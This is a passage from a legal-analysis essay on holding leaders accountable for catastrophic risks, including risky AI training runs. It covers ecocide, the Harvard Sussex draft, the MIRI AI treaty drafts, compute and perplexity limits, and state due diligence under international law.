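| "widespread" | The damage reaches a large area, another country, a whole ecosystem or species, or many people | Required unless the damage is long-term |
| "long-term" | Nature cannot repair the damage within a reasonable time | Required unless the damage is widespread |
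| "environment" | The planet with its life, ice, rock, water and air, and also outer space | Does not mention people separately |

Mackintosh describes the proposed crime as "creating a dangerous situation", so no damage has to occur. The war crime of environmental damage is much narrower, because it requires an international armed conflict and damage that is at once severe, widespread and long-term.

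The Yugoslavia tribunal also used the phrase "substantial likelihood," so whether the president's 10 percent chance would qualify is as uncertain under this definition as under the tribunal's test. A 1 percent chance would probably not qualify, however great the damage, because the definition doesn't lower the required likelihood when the potential harm is greater.

The definition also refers only to "acts". Mackintosh and Rachel Killean, a lawyer at the University of Sydney, both take this to include failing to act. But a minister on trial for ignoring a leaking dam could point out that the text does not mention omissions, and that Article 22 requires judges to read it strictly.

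### "Unlawful" and "wanton"

The panel deliberately did not say which law an "unlawful" act must break. Mackintosh explains that international environmental law contains few firm prohibitions, so most of the rules a prosecutor could use are national. If the advisers' country had a regulation against untested training runs, a president who broke it would satisfy this part of the definition, without anyone having to weigh harms against benefits. But the same act could be criminal in one country and lawful in another, and a president who controls parliament could have the regulation repealed before acting.

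"Wanton" is meant to cover destructive acts that no law forbids. Under the definition, an act is wanton if the accused shows reckless disregard for damage that would be "clearly excessive" compared with "the social and economic benefits anticipated". The panel took the word from the law of war, where it appears in a rule on destroying property.

The test does not make clear whether judges should discount possible damage by its probability. Suppose a government plans a project that it expects to bring in $200 billion but that has a 10 percent chance of causing $1 trillion in environmental damage. Without discounting, the damage is five times the benefit. Multiplied by its probability, the damage comes to $100 billion, half the benefit. The phrase "would be clearly excessive" fits the first reading slightly better, but a defendant could argue for the second.

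Killean, in *Invited Experts on Ecocide Question*, reads the definition of ecocide as requiring proof that the accused recognised that the damage would be clearly excessive compared with the anticipated benefits. On that reading, it is very hard to convict someone who is optimistic about the benefits. For example, a president who expects a new AI system to cure most diseases can honestly think that almost no damage would be excessive.

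Killean cautiously supports the crime but would change this test. She would at least drop "clearly" and consider standards such as "unjustified risk", which some national laws use. She also suggests that some harms, such as the extinction of a species, might be criminal whatever the benefit. Some environmentalists object to weighing nature against human gain at all. Christina Voigt, who sat on the panel, replied that a definition centred purely on nature might have been less likely to be adopted. Darryl Robinson, another lawyer, defends some kind of balancing because people can hardly live without affecting the environment, and without balancing the law would criminalise too many of them.

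### Vagueness and causation

People must be able to know what a criminal law prohibits. Killean thinks this is a real difficulty for ecocide, because environmental law mostly leaves each country to decide how to balance nature against the economy. She proposes keeping the general definition and adding a list of examples, with a residual category for new kinds of harm. This would help with oil spills and rainforest destruction, but less with new technologies, because any dangers the drafters had not foreseen would be covered only by the residual category.

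Causation is easier to prove for ecocide, because the prosecutor does not have to show that the damage would not have happened without the accused. Mackintosh considers this especially important for climate change. But the accused must still have known that "those acts" were substantially likely to cause severe damage. One new coal plant makes little difference to the climate, but a national programme of a hundred plants might meet this requirement, though its defenders would say that other countries would have burned the coal anyway.

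A rival proposal would avoid the need for a new crime. The International Union for Conservation of Nature and the American branch of the International Law Association want to add "environmental destruction" to the crimes against humanity covered by a convention that states are negotiating. According to *Criminalising Catastrophe* (Mehta, 2026), the convention would oblige states to prevent and prosecute these crimes themselves, which would reduce the burden on the ICC. But it would keep the Rome Statute's requirement of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians, which a laboratory accident would not meet.

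### Which decisions would be crimes?

Here is roughly how each definition would apply to some decisions that leaders have made or might make.

| Decision | Postericide | Omnicide | Ecocide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep nuclear missiles ready to launch on warning | Possibly, if the leader knows the danger is unjustified | No | Probably not; the chance of war in any one term of office is likely too low |
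| Fund work that makes a flu virus spread more easily | Only if the virus could bring humanity near extinction | No | Unlikely, unless a damaging escape is a real prospect |
| Leave a climate treaty | Possibly, but not if the leader thinks climate change is a hoax | No | Probably not; leaving does not itself emit anything |
| Clear a large rainforest for farmland | Unlikely | No | Yes, if it is unlawful or the damage clearly outweighs the benefits |
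| Cool the planet with reflective particles | Possibly, if a sudden stop would be catastrophic | No | Depends on the benefits the leader expects |
| Train an AI system with a 10 percent chance of killing a million people | No | No | Only if judges treat people as part of the environment |
| Train an AI system with a 10 percent chance of killing everyone | Probably, though the defence would say that nobody understands the mechanism | No | Same problem as above |
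| Release a virus in order to kill everyone | Yes | Yes | Probably |

The president in the running example would probably not be guilty of any of the three crimes. A million deaths would be one of the worst disasters in history, but that is about one person in 8,000, far from extinction. The president also doesn't want anyone to die. For ecocide, a prosecutor could argue that people are part of the biosphere and that the definition mentions "grave impacts on human life". That argument is not absurd, but the defence would answer that the clause covers damage to nature that also hurts people. An ecocide case would be stronger against a leader whose virus also infected wild birds and mammals.

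To cover the president, states would need to define a crime by the risk of mass death, not of near extinction or damage to nature. They could adapt the panel's definition quite easily, for example by criminalizing unlawful or wanton acts committed with knowledge of a substantial likelihood of killing a very large number of people. The words "substantial" and "wanton" would raise the same difficulties here, and no government has proposed such a crime.

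### Adding ecocide to the Rome Statute

Vanuatu, Fiji and Samoa formally proposed ecocide on 9 September 2024, using the panel's definition, according to Weiss, Ruiz and colleagues (2025), in *Paper on Ecocide for presentation at the ICCBA General Assembly*, a briefing for lawyers who practise at the ICC. The Democratic Republic of the Congo later supported them. Article 121 of the Rome Statute sets out what has to happen:

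1. A member sends the text to the UN Secretary-General, who circulates it to the other members.
2. At least three months later, a majority of the members present and voting decides whether to take it up.
3. If the members cannot reach consensus, two-thirds of all of them have to vote for it. With 125 members, that means 84.
4. A change to the list of crimes takes effect only for members that ratify it, one year after each of them does so.

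Members had not adopted the ecocide amendment by 2026, according to Kauffman, Haas and colleagues (2026), who track environmental laws around the world. A working group of the Assembly of States Parties has the proposal, but The Brussels Times' *Campaign for recognition of ecocide enters new phase at international court* judged it too soon to expect the required majority. *Why Criminalize Ecocide?*, from Promise Institute Europe, supports the crime but calls amending the Statute "a Herculean task". The Assembly also shortened its 2026 session from 11 days to 8, which gave members less time to meet (Jimenez Martinez, 2026, *Governing Under Siege*).

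Members have moved slowly even on aggression, a crime the Statute has listed from the start. They agreed on a definition in 2010, but only 49 of the 125 members have ratified it, according to ASIL. In 2025 five members, including Vanuatu, proposed widening the court's jurisdiction over aggression. The Assembly of States Parties did not adopt the change and scheduled a special session on it for 2029.

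Some countries are making ecocide a crime in their own law. Belgium's law came into force on 1 September 2026, and Croatia's government approved a bill two weeks later, according to Stop Ecocide International's *Breaking News*. The Belgian crime requires an unlawful act that actually causes damage, so it is not an endangerment offence. Governments may find endangerment the easiest part of the panel's definition to leave out, although it matters most for risk.

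Even if the ICC's members adopted a new crime, the court would be unable to try many leaders for it. Under Article 121, the court cannot try a new crime committed by nationals of a member country that has not accepted it, or on that country's territory. When the members added some war crimes in 2010, they declared that the same exemption covered countries that have not joined the court. If they did so again, an American or Chinese president whose project threatened Fiji's reefs would be exempt even if Fiji had accepted the crime.

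The court also could not apply the crime to acts committed before it took effect. According to a post on Lewis & Clark Law School's environmental law blog, this is unfair in the case of climate change, because Western countries did much of their polluting before any such crime existed. The objection is weaker for future technologies, provided governments accept the new crime before a leader orders the risky act.

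## Could a technology treaty make leaders personally liable?

Adding a crime to the Rome Statute is slow, and the ICC might still be unable to try leaders whose countries rejected the new crime. Governments could instead write a separate treaty about one technology that defines a crime and leaves trials to national courts, as the treaties on hijacking, hostage-taking and torture do. Those courts could try a head of government if the treaty expressly removed immunity. The AI agreements governments have signed contain no criminal offences, and the AI treaties researchers have drafted would punish only researchers and companies, if they punished anyone.

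### How a treaty reaches a person

Most treaties that create international crimes work in much the same way:

1. The treaty defines an offence.
2. Each member makes it a crime in its own law, with serious penalties.
3. Each member gives its courts jurisdiction over suspects on its territory, including foreigners who acted abroad.
4. A member that finds a suspect must either extradite them or submit the case to its own prosecutors.

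Treaties with this duty cover aircraft hijacking and sabotage, attacks on diplomats, hostage-taking, theft of nuclear material, torture and crimes against shipping (Meselson and Robinson, 2003, *A Draft Convention to Prohibit Biological and Chemical Weapons*).

Two of these treaties make it a crime to create a danger. Under the 1971 convention on civil aviation, it is an offence to damage an aircraft in a way that is likely to endanger its safety in flight. Under the 1980 convention on nuclear material, it is an offence to handle the material "without lawful authority" in a way that is likely to cause death. Neither is much use for prosecuting a president, because the president is usually the one who gives lawful authority.

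A duty to prosecute or extradite doesn't remove immunity by itself. The ICJ held in the *Arrest Warrant* case that treaties with this duty leave a serving minister's immunity in place. In *Pinochet*, the House of Lords rejected functional immunity for torture, but its argument relied on torture being official by definition, so that immunity for officials would have left the duty with little to apply to. Private people can hijack aircraft and private companies can train AI systems, so a duty to prosecute them would still apply to many cases if officials were immune. A court could not easily infer that states had meant to give up that immunity.

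Article IV of the Genocide Convention comes closer to express wording because it refers to "constitutionally responsible rulers". Even this may establish only that rulers are responsible for the crime, not when a foreign court may try them. The Convention does not oblige a state to prosecute a visiting ruler accused of genocide elsewhere.

### What the weapons conventions omit

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 forbid states from developing, producing or stockpiling these weapons. Both require members to ban the same activities on their territory, but only the chemical treaty explicitly requires criminal laws, which must also cover a member's nationals abroad. As Meselson and Robinson point out, neither treaty requires a member to prosecute a foreigner for acts committed in another country, and neither deals with extradition.

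Suppose a defence minister orders a secret anthrax factory built in their own country and later takes a holiday in a country that has joined both the Biological Weapons Convention and the Rome Statute. The minister's government has broken the Convention, but the Convention does not require the host country to arrest the minister. The Rome Statute does not require an arrest either, because it covers only the use of such weapons.

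### The Harvard Sussex draft

To close this gap, Meselson and Robinson began work on a criminal treaty in 1996 and developed it at meetings with lawyers in 1997 and 1998. Crawford, Dugard and colleagues wrote the current text, which appears in *A Draft Convention to Prohibit Biological and Chemical Weapons* (1998). The treaty is usually named after the Harvard Sussex Program, the research group that Meselson and Robinson ran.

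Under Article I, a person commits an offence by knowingly doing any of the following:

- developing, producing, acquiring, stockpiling, keeping or transferring a biological or chemical weapon;
- using one, or preparing to use one;
- building, acquiring or keeping a facility intended for producing them;
- helping, encouraging, ordering or directing someone else to do these things;
- attempting any of these offences;
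- threatening to use such a weapon.

Under the draft, a leader could be guilty even if nobody fell ill. A leader who ordered a weapons factory, for example, would be guilty before it had produced anything. Under existing law, prosecutors have usually needed a victim. *Commentary to the Draft Convention*, a legal guide from the same program, gives the example of Frans van Anraat, a Dutch trader convicted of complicity in war crimes for supplying Iraq with chemicals for poison gas. If Iraq had never used the gas, there would have been no war crime for him to assist.

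This makes the draft the closest model for a treaty on dangerous technology, but the draft does not punish recklessness. It copies the two weapons conventions, which define a weapon mainly by purpose. A germ counts as a weapon only if its type and quantity have no justification for "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". A health minister who pays for risky flu research in the hope of better vaccines is not developing a weapon, however careless the laboratory is. A similar test for AI would not cover the president in the example, who wants a useful system and does not want to hurt anyone.

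It is unclear whether the draft would allow leaders to be tried. Article II(3) says that acting "in an official capacity" is not a defence. Like the similar clause in the Nuremberg Charter, this does not necessarily remove immunity from trial, and the text mentions neither immunity nor heads of state. The *Commentary* explains that the clause is not meant to cover heads of state and certain senior officials while they are in office, where this would seriously interfere with their duties. On this reading, members could prosecute or extradite former heads of state. The reading is reasonable, but a judge who required express words to remove immunity, as Lord Goff did in *Pinochet*, might not accept it.

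It is similarly unclear which courts could hold the trial. Article V(2) requires members to establish jurisdiction over any suspect on their territory whom they do not extradite. Meselson and Robinson take this to cover all the offences, wherever the suspect acted. In the *Commentary*'s narrower reading, the paragraph adds no new ground of jurisdiction. A country with no other link to the case would then have a duty to try only people who had used the weapons, not a foreign ex-president who had merely developed them.

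### Why states did not adopt it

The Netherlands presented the draft to an EU working group in January 2002, and the delegations agreed to pass it on to their governments. In April the British government listed the idea among eleven possible measures against biological weapons, and in November it wrote that it was ready to see the draft "taken forward". But no government seems to have taken it to the UN General Assembly, the route its supporters had suggested. The *Commentary*, as updated in about 2008, still named only two states that had publicly taken note of the draft.

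Governments do not seem to have explained why they dropped the draft treaty, so the reasons are partly guesswork. After the attacks of September 2001, they were mainly worried about terrorists. In April 2004 the Security Council adopted Resolution 1540, which requires every country to outlaw work on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons by "any non-State actor". That addressed their main worry without covering officials. The draft would also have exposed governments' own ministers and generals to arrest abroad, which probably made it hard for them to sponsor.

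### Whom the draft AI treaties would punish

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task. Its researchers wrote two draft treaties in 2025: *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) and *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Both would ban large training runs, put AI chips under inspection and restrict research that could lead to superintelligence.

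The duties in both drafts fall on states. Under Article IX, each member sets up a national agency to penalise "domestic researchers and organizations" that do restricted research. Scher and colleagues think the penalties may need to be severe, and cite the prison terms in the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946. But the agency would be part of the government, so it seems unlikely to penalise a president who ordered the research.

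A note in each draft goes further, suggesting that members might explore widening crimes against humanity to cover a researcher who "deliberately seeks" to develop superintelligence "at the expense of the people of Earth". The wider definition would not cover the president, who is not a researcher and hopes the system will help people.

The drafts are much tougher on states. If diplomacy and sanctions fail, Article XII allows members to sabotage, seize or bomb AI hardware, even in countries that never joined. Members agree not to treat a necessary and proportionate strike as aggression. If the president's country broke the treaty, another government could bomb the laboratory, but the president would not have committed a crime under the treaty. The leader who ordered the bombing would get some legal protection. That protection would be weaker if the target country had not joined, because a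 treaty cannot take away a non-member's rights, and the UN Charter prevails over other treaties in any case.

The two drafts differ over who decides whether a state has broken the rules. In Scher and colleagues' draft, the United States and China are initially the only members of the executive council and must agree, so either could block a finding against its own president. In the other draft, a council of 15 decides by majority, without a veto.

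Both also presume that anyone who exceeds the limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. Inspectors may well need such a rule, but it would not work in a criminal trial, where the prosecutor normally has to prove what the accused intended.

An earlier draft treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), sets no penalties for individuals. It would have states ban AI training above a set amount of computation and report suspected violators, including individuals, to the UN Security Council. It leaves the consequences for those individuals to the Council and national law.

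Oscar Pearce, in *Enforcing an AI Moratorium*, argues that drafters should learn from the ICC. People who compare AI treaties with nuclear inspections overlook that private companies do most of the development, he writes, and the ICC is the leading example of a body that enforces international duties on someone other than a state. He recommends two of its features:

- **Complementarity.** The international body acts only when national authorities fail to, so there is no need to design a system of jurisdiction from scratch.
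- **Cooperation.** Members have detailed duties to help, which would matter in a case where the chips, the engineers and the company were in different countries.

Pearce worries mainly about companies that break the rules in one country and profit in another. He doubts that states would agree to put AI development under an international criminal court, and notes that the ICC cannot try companies. His proposal is sensible for companies but would work less well against heads of government. Complementarity would help in principle, since a president's own prosecutors are the least likely to act. But the proposal would also need states to cooperate, and Mongolia and Hungary did not cooperate with the ICC when a leader visited.

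### Clauses that would reach the president

No existing draft would do the job alone, but most of the necessary parts exist somewhere.

| Clause | What it would provide | Nearest model |
|---|---|---|
| Limit | Nobody may start a training run above a fixed size without international approval | MIRI drafts, Article IV |
| Offence | Anyone who knowingly orders, approves or carries out such a run commits a crime, whether or not harm follows | Harvard Sussex draft, Article I |
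| Immunity | Members give up the personal and functional immunity of their officials for this crime, in one another's courts | Rome Statute, Article 27, which does this for the ICC |
| Jurisdiction | Members can try any suspect they find, wherever the run took place | Harvard Sussex draft, Article V, on the broad reading |
| Duty to act | Members must prosecute or extradite suspects | Harvard Sussex draft, Article VIII |
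| Time limits | The crime never becomes too old to prosecute | Rome Statute, Article 29 |
| Exit | A member that leaves remains bound for earlier acts | Rome Statute, Article 127 |

Governments would find the immunity clause the hardest to accept. ICC members have agreed that an international court may try their serving leaders, which is a smaller step than letting every other member's courts do so. A treaty could compromise by removing only functional immunity and delaying trial until the leader left office, as the Special Tribunal for Ukraine does. The clause on time limits would then matter more, because a president might stay in power for decades.

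These clauses make the case against the president fairly simple. The prosecutor has to show only that the president ordered the run, knew it would exceed the limit and had no approval. The prosecutor does not have to show that deaths were likely, that the president accepted them or that anyone died, so it no longer matters whether the advisers put the risk at 1 percent or 10 percent.

Because the limit is so simple, a president who stayed just under it would commit no crime, even if every adviser predicted a disaster. A president could also go to prison for exceeding it on a harmless medical project, unless the treaty allowed exceptions. The MIRI drafts allow some, including for medical technology and self-driving cars.

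A cautious president could also avoid knowing the size of the run by telling the laboratory to beat the rival's system and leaving its size to the engineers. The treaty could make this harder by requiring the head of government to sign every application for a large run. A president who let a large run go ahead without signing would then have broken a specific duty. French courts looked for a duty of this kind in Agnès Buzyn's case and did not find one.

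### Why the offence needs a number

The AI drafts cap the number of arithmetic operations in a training run, known as FLOP, at 10²⁴, or a million billion billion. A ban on "dangerous" training would instead leave judges to decide afterwards how much danger was too much, which is also a problem for postericide. MIRI's drafts also ban further training of existing models that uses more than 10²³ operations, and require approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴.

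Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a system can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training it. Their draft therefore limits computation, which is easier to plan and check. It leaves clusters of up to 16 Nvidia H100 chips unmonitored. At each chip's top speed of about 989 trillion operations a second, 16 of them would need about a week to reach 10²² operations and about two years to reach 10²⁴. Breaking the main limit in a reasonable time requires a much larger cluster, which inspectors are more likely to find.

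For a prosecutor, this kind of limit is close to ideal, because engineers calculate the size of a run before it starts and can tell the president. It still has weaknesses:

- **Counting.** Miotti counts 32-bit operations, while MIRI's drafts use 16-bit equivalents or the total number of operations, whichever is higher. Both arrive at 10²⁴, but they could count the same run differently, and a defence lawyer would make the most of any doubt.
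- **Staying just below.** The *Commentary* to the Harvard Sussex draft rejects a minimum scale because it would create a "safe harbor" for people who deliberately stayed under it. AI drafters cannot avoid one, since most small training runs are harmless.
- **Progress.** Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given ability falls threefold each year. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. At that rate, developers could match it within the limit after about 15 months, because 3 to the power of 1.26 is 4.

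The obvious way to keep up with progress is to keep lowering the limit. Under MIRI's drafts, the head of the treaty's technical body can lower it immediately in an emergency, for up to thirty days. This creates a difficulty for criminal law, because people must be able to know the rule before they act. The treaty could apply the limit in force on the day a run began, but then finishing a dangerous run already under way would be lawful unless the agency also ordered it to stop.

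Companies have recently argued about a different measure, perplexity, which scores how well a model predicts the next fragment of text. A lower score is better. On 22 November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers commit to common limits based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would not cross the first limit until they had reached an agreed milestone in monitoring AI behaviour. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that eight days later OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, also called for agreed limits, with safeguards before each step.

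Perplexity is appealing because it tracks ability more directly than computation does. OpenAI's score, on a logarithmic scale, was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 when its models began solving open mathematical problems, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70.

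Jared Kaplan of Anthropic, a rival developer, replied on 4 December that the companies' scores are not comparable, because each tests its models on its own private code. Anthropic also splits words into more fragments, which lowers its score per fragment (Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). If two models predict a word equally well, with a total error of 1.2, the one that splits it into two fragments scores 0.6 and the one that splits it into three scores 0.4. A court could not fairly imprison one developer and acquit the other because of that difference.

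Kaplan also objected that the score doesn't capture the effects of later training. The Rupture Brief reported that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both scored about 0.904, but Anthropic's own capability index puts them at 127 and 142.5. The difference came from later training, chiefly reinforcement learning, in which a model gets rewards for good answers. Kaplan warned that limiting only the first stage of training would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. MIRI's drafts partly avoid this problem by also counting the computation used in reinforcement learning.

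Even if the companies agreed on a common test, a limit on perplexity would be harder to use in a criminal law than a limit on computation. Developers can forecast a model's perplexity but learn the true value only by training the model. A president who broke the limit because a forecast was wrong would have a good defence. Perplexity may still be the better warning sign for engineers.

### Leaving the treaty, or never joining

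A treaty clause removing immunity applies only between the treaty's members. If a president's country never joined, a member that arrested the president during a visit would violate its duty to that country to respect the president's immunity, even if the treaty required the arrest. Functional immunity would probably still apply after the president left office. The clause would therefore be least effective against governments determined to go ahead with the technology, because they could decline to join.

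To discourage countries from staying out, MIRI's drafts would have members normally refuse to sell non-members AI chips or the machines that make them. That would hurt most countries, but it would matter less to a government that could make its own.

Treaties also often allow reservations, which let a state join without accepting a particular clause, and a clause exposing presidents to foreign courts would be an obvious candidate. The Harvard Sussex draft forbids reservations. It also has no withdrawal clause, and under the general law of treaties a state can leave such a treaty only if the members meant to allow withdrawal or the treaty's nature implies a right to withdraw.

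The AI drafts let a state withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, wording also found in nuclear arms control treaties. North Korea used a similar clause to leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Miotti's draft requires six months' notice and MIRI's requires twelve. Under MIRI's draft, the state must also give up or disable its large chip clusters before leaving, and other members may still attack its AI projects afterwards.

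A president who planned ahead could therefore give notice, wait for the withdrawal to take effect and order the run without committing the treaty's crime. In the example, the rival government is about a year behind, so twelve months' notice would use up the whole lead if the laboratory stopped work. A president willing to hide the work from inspectors could instead start during the notice period. That would be a crime under the treaty, but once the country had left, the other members would probably have to wait for the president to travel or for a new government to hand the president over.

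## What must a state do when its decisions endanger other countries?

A president can withdraw a country from an AI treaty by giving notice, but cannot withdraw it from customary international law. For example, Foster (2025) explains in *The 2025 International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States* that customary law on climate change still binds the United States, even though it has left the Paris Agreement.

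Customary international law requires a state to take reasonable care that activities on its territory do not cause significant harm abroad. Because this duty falls on the state, holding the state responsible does not require arresting its head of state or proving what that person intended. But the duty grew out of disputes about pollution, and lawyers disagree about how far it extends beyond the environment.

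### From a smelter to the climate

In the 1920s and 1930s, sulphur fumes from a smelter at Trail, in British Columbia, drifted south and damaged crops and trees in the US state of Washington. Canada and the United States sent the dispute to arbitrators, who decided in 1941 that no state may use its territory, or permit its use, in a way that causes injury by fumes in another country. This rule applied only if the case was "of serious consequence" and there was clear and convincing evidence of injury. The arbitrators held Canada responsible for the smelter, although a private company owned it, and set rules for the smelter's future operation.

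The *Corfu Channel* case arose from the deaths of more than 40 sailors in October 1946, when two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters. The ICJ never established who had laid the mines, but in 1949 it held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about the minefield and had warned nobody. The judges wrote that no state may knowingly let anyone use its territory to violate another country's rights.

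In *Pulp Mills* (2010), the ICJ held that a state must use "all the means at its disposal" to avoid activities that significantly damage another state's environment. The court found that Uruguay had broken a river treaty by authorising a mill on the river it shares with Argentina without first informing Argentina properly. But Argentina had not proved that the mill was polluting the river unlawfully, so the mill kept running.

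In each of these cases the danger came from one identifiable place and threatened a neighbour or passing ships, but climate change has millions of sources. In March 2023, after a campaign started by law students and led by Vanuatu, the UN General Assembly asked the ICJ what states must do about it. In a unanimous advisory opinion in July 2025, the ICJ applied the duty to prevent harm to the climate system, rejecting some governments' argument that the duty covers only direct harm across a border. The opinion is not binding, but the customary rules it describes bind every state.

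### What due diligence requires

The duty is one of conduct, so a state does not break it merely because harm occurs. It breaks it by failing to take the measures within its power. The ICJ's account of those measures includes the following:

- pass laws to regulate the activity, and enforce them;
- look for the scientific information needed to judge how likely and how serious the harm is;
- take account of international standards, including non-binding ones;
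- assess the risk of a proposed activity;
- notify and consult other states about a risk of significant harm, where this is necessary to decide on precautions.

Richer and more capable states have to do more. If the duty covers AI, the United States and China would have to do the most.

The ICJ measures risk by both the probability and the severity of harm, and requires a state to take more care as these increase, though it gave no formula. The International Law Commission's 2001 draft articles on preventing transboundary harm expressly include "a low probability of causing disastrous transboundary harm". Article 30 of the Rome Statute, by contrast, takes no account of how many people might die.

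Scientific uncertainty is a weak defence for a state. The ICJ, drawing on the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, held that a state fails to exercise due diligence if it disregards "plausible indications of potential risks". The test is also objective. A president who sincerely believes the lowest of several estimates may lack the awareness that recklessness requires, but the state may still have failed to take reasonable care. A president's refusal to read a memo about the risk does not help the state either, because due diligence includes finding out what the risks are.

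The court set an unusually strict standard for the climate, partly because the risk is "indisputably established". Experts still dispute the risks of AI, so a judge might start from a more ordinary standard of care and raise it because of how many people could die.

Foster calls the duty to regulate private actors the "golden thread" of the opinion. This duty matters a great deal for AI because private companies build most of the leading systems. Under due diligence, nobody has to prove that the state directed or controlled the company, because the wrongful conduct is the state's own failure to regulate. A government that let a company start a dangerous training run without any licence or inspection could be in breach even if it had not requested the run.

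### When a risk alone is a breach

Around 2011 Costa Rica began building a road about 160 kilometres long, much of it beside Nicaragua's San Juan River, without first assessing how the work might affect the river. In 2015 the ICJ found that Nicaragua had not proved significant harm, but that Costa Rica had broken international law by failing to make the assessment. A state can therefore break the law by creating a risk without assessing it, even if the project causes no significant harm.

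It was less clear whether a state could be in breach for inadequate precautions that caused no harm. In *Pulp Mills* and the Costa Rican case, the judges seemed to treat procedural duties separately, and to require actual harm before finding that a state had failed in its duty of prevention. Jutta Brunnée, in Völkerrechtsblog's *The Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States in Respect of Climate Change* (2025), finds that separation unconvincing because assessing a danger and warning others about it are part of how a state prevents harm. She thinks the climate opinion has now corrected this. The judges wrote there that an act can make a state responsible "whether the act causes harm or not".

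An earlier judgment supports the opposite conclusion. Bosnia had sued Serbia over the genocide at Srebrenica in July 1995, when Bosnian Serb forces killed about 8,000 Muslim men and boys. The ICJ (2007) found that Serbia had not committed the genocide. It also found that Serbia had not been complicit, because Bosnia had not proved that Serbia's leaders knew genocide was about to happen. But the court held that Serbia had broken its duty to *prevent* genocide. Serbia had supported the Bosnian Serb forces with money and arms and had more influence over them than any other state, but it did nothing to stop them.

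Serbia had a duty to act once it knew, or should normally have known, of a serious danger of genocide, even if it was not certain that genocide would occur. But a state breaches this duty only if genocide follows. If it does not, a state that stood by "cannot be held responsible a posteriori", meaning after the fact. The judges relied on the International Law Commission's rule about duties to prevent a particular event.

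A government whose training run ended safely would quote that passage in its defence. The best answer is that the two duties differ. The Genocide Convention requires states to prevent a specific event, so a state breaches that duty only if the event occurs. The environmental duty, as the ICJ now describes it, requires states to act carefully while a risk exists, so a state can breach it even if no harm follows. The judges in the Bosnian case also said they did not intend to set a rule for every duty of prevention.

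That answer is persuasive but untested. By 2025 greenhouse gases were already causing significant harm, so the judges did not have to consider a danger that passed without hurting anyone.

| What the state failed to do | Is it a breach if no harm follows? | Main authority |
|---|---|---|
| Assess the danger to other countries | Yes | Costa Rican road case, 2015 |
| Notify and consult the countries at risk | Yes, where the duty applies | *Pulp Mills*, 2010, under a river treaty |
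| Take adequate precautions | Probably | Climate opinion, 2025 |
| Prevent a genocide | No | Bosnian Genocide judgment, 2007 |

### Does the duty extend beyond the environment?

Verfassungsblog's *Doing the Utmost* (2025) describes due diligence as the standard for judging how well a state performs some other obligation, not as a duty in its own right. A lawyer therefore has to name that obligation first. In the climate opinion, it was the duty to prevent significant harm to the environment. That duty could well cover a laboratory virus that also infects wild birds, but it is less likely to cover an AI system that shuts down hospitals, which harms people but does little to the environment.

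The Commission's 2001 articles are wider, since they cover harm to people and property. But they are not a treaty, and they apply only to harm that an activity causes through its "physical consequences", which may exclude harm that spreads through computer networks. The rule in *Corfu Channel* is wider still, but the case concerned a state that knew of the danger.

Lawyers have already debated much of this question in relation to cyber operations. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), an expert guide to how international law applies to these operations, recognizes a limited duty of due diligence. Eric Talbot Jensen, a law professor, writes in the Lieber Institute's *The ICJ Advisory Opinion on Climate Change and Cyber Operations* (2026) that the duty applies only to serious harm that the state knows about, and does not require the state to prevent or even monitor harmful operations.

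Jensen expects some governments to borrow the stricter climate standard for cyberspace, and this worries him. The standard would require governments to monitor networks on their territory, regulate private companies much more closely and warn the likely victims of risky operations. He thinks it would probably have prohibited Stuxnet, the malware inserted into Iran's nuclear facilities, and the cyber operations that helped American forces capture Maduro. He accepts that the ICJ said none of this and that its opinion gives no immediate cause for alarm.

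His practical objections are weaker for AI training. Large runs are few and need enormous data centres, so a government can supervise them without reading its citizens' messages. It would also be strange for the law to protect orchards in Washington State from fumes but not hospital patients in Germany from a runaway program. Still, customary law depends on what states do and accept as law, so this inconsistency could last a long time. No international court has yet applied the duty of prevention to the development of AI.

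### The argument from the right to life

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, take a different route, through human rights. They argue that states already have a legal duty to regulate the risk that AI will cause human extinction. Their reasoning is roughly this:

1. Experts disagree about whether AI could end humanity, but they generally accept that the risk is above zero.
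2. Under the precautionary principle, scientific uncertainty is no reason to delay action against serious or irreversible harm. The principle belongs to general international law and covers dangerous technology as well as the environment.
3. The right to life obliges states to protect people from threats, including uncertain threats and those that private companies create.
4. States must therefore regulate the development of AI.

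The first step is sound, but a risk above zero is not enough, because almost any technology carries some risk. "Plausible indications" is a better threshold, and AI probably meets it. Druzin and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which more than a third of researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe at least as bad as all-out nuclear war.

The second step is the most disputed, and Druzin and colleagues acknowledge the authorities against it. A World Trade Organization panel observed in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a principle of general or customary law. The legal scholar Arie Trouwborst confines the principle to the environment. Lawyers also disagree about whether it obliges governments to act or only justifies their acting. Druzin and colleagues think developers should have to prove their systems safe before selling them, but concede that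 this reading of the principle lacks enough international support. The ICJ declined to reverse the burden of proof in this way in *Pulp Mills*. The climate opinion gives their argument some support because it makes precaution part of due diligence, but only within the duty to protect the environment.

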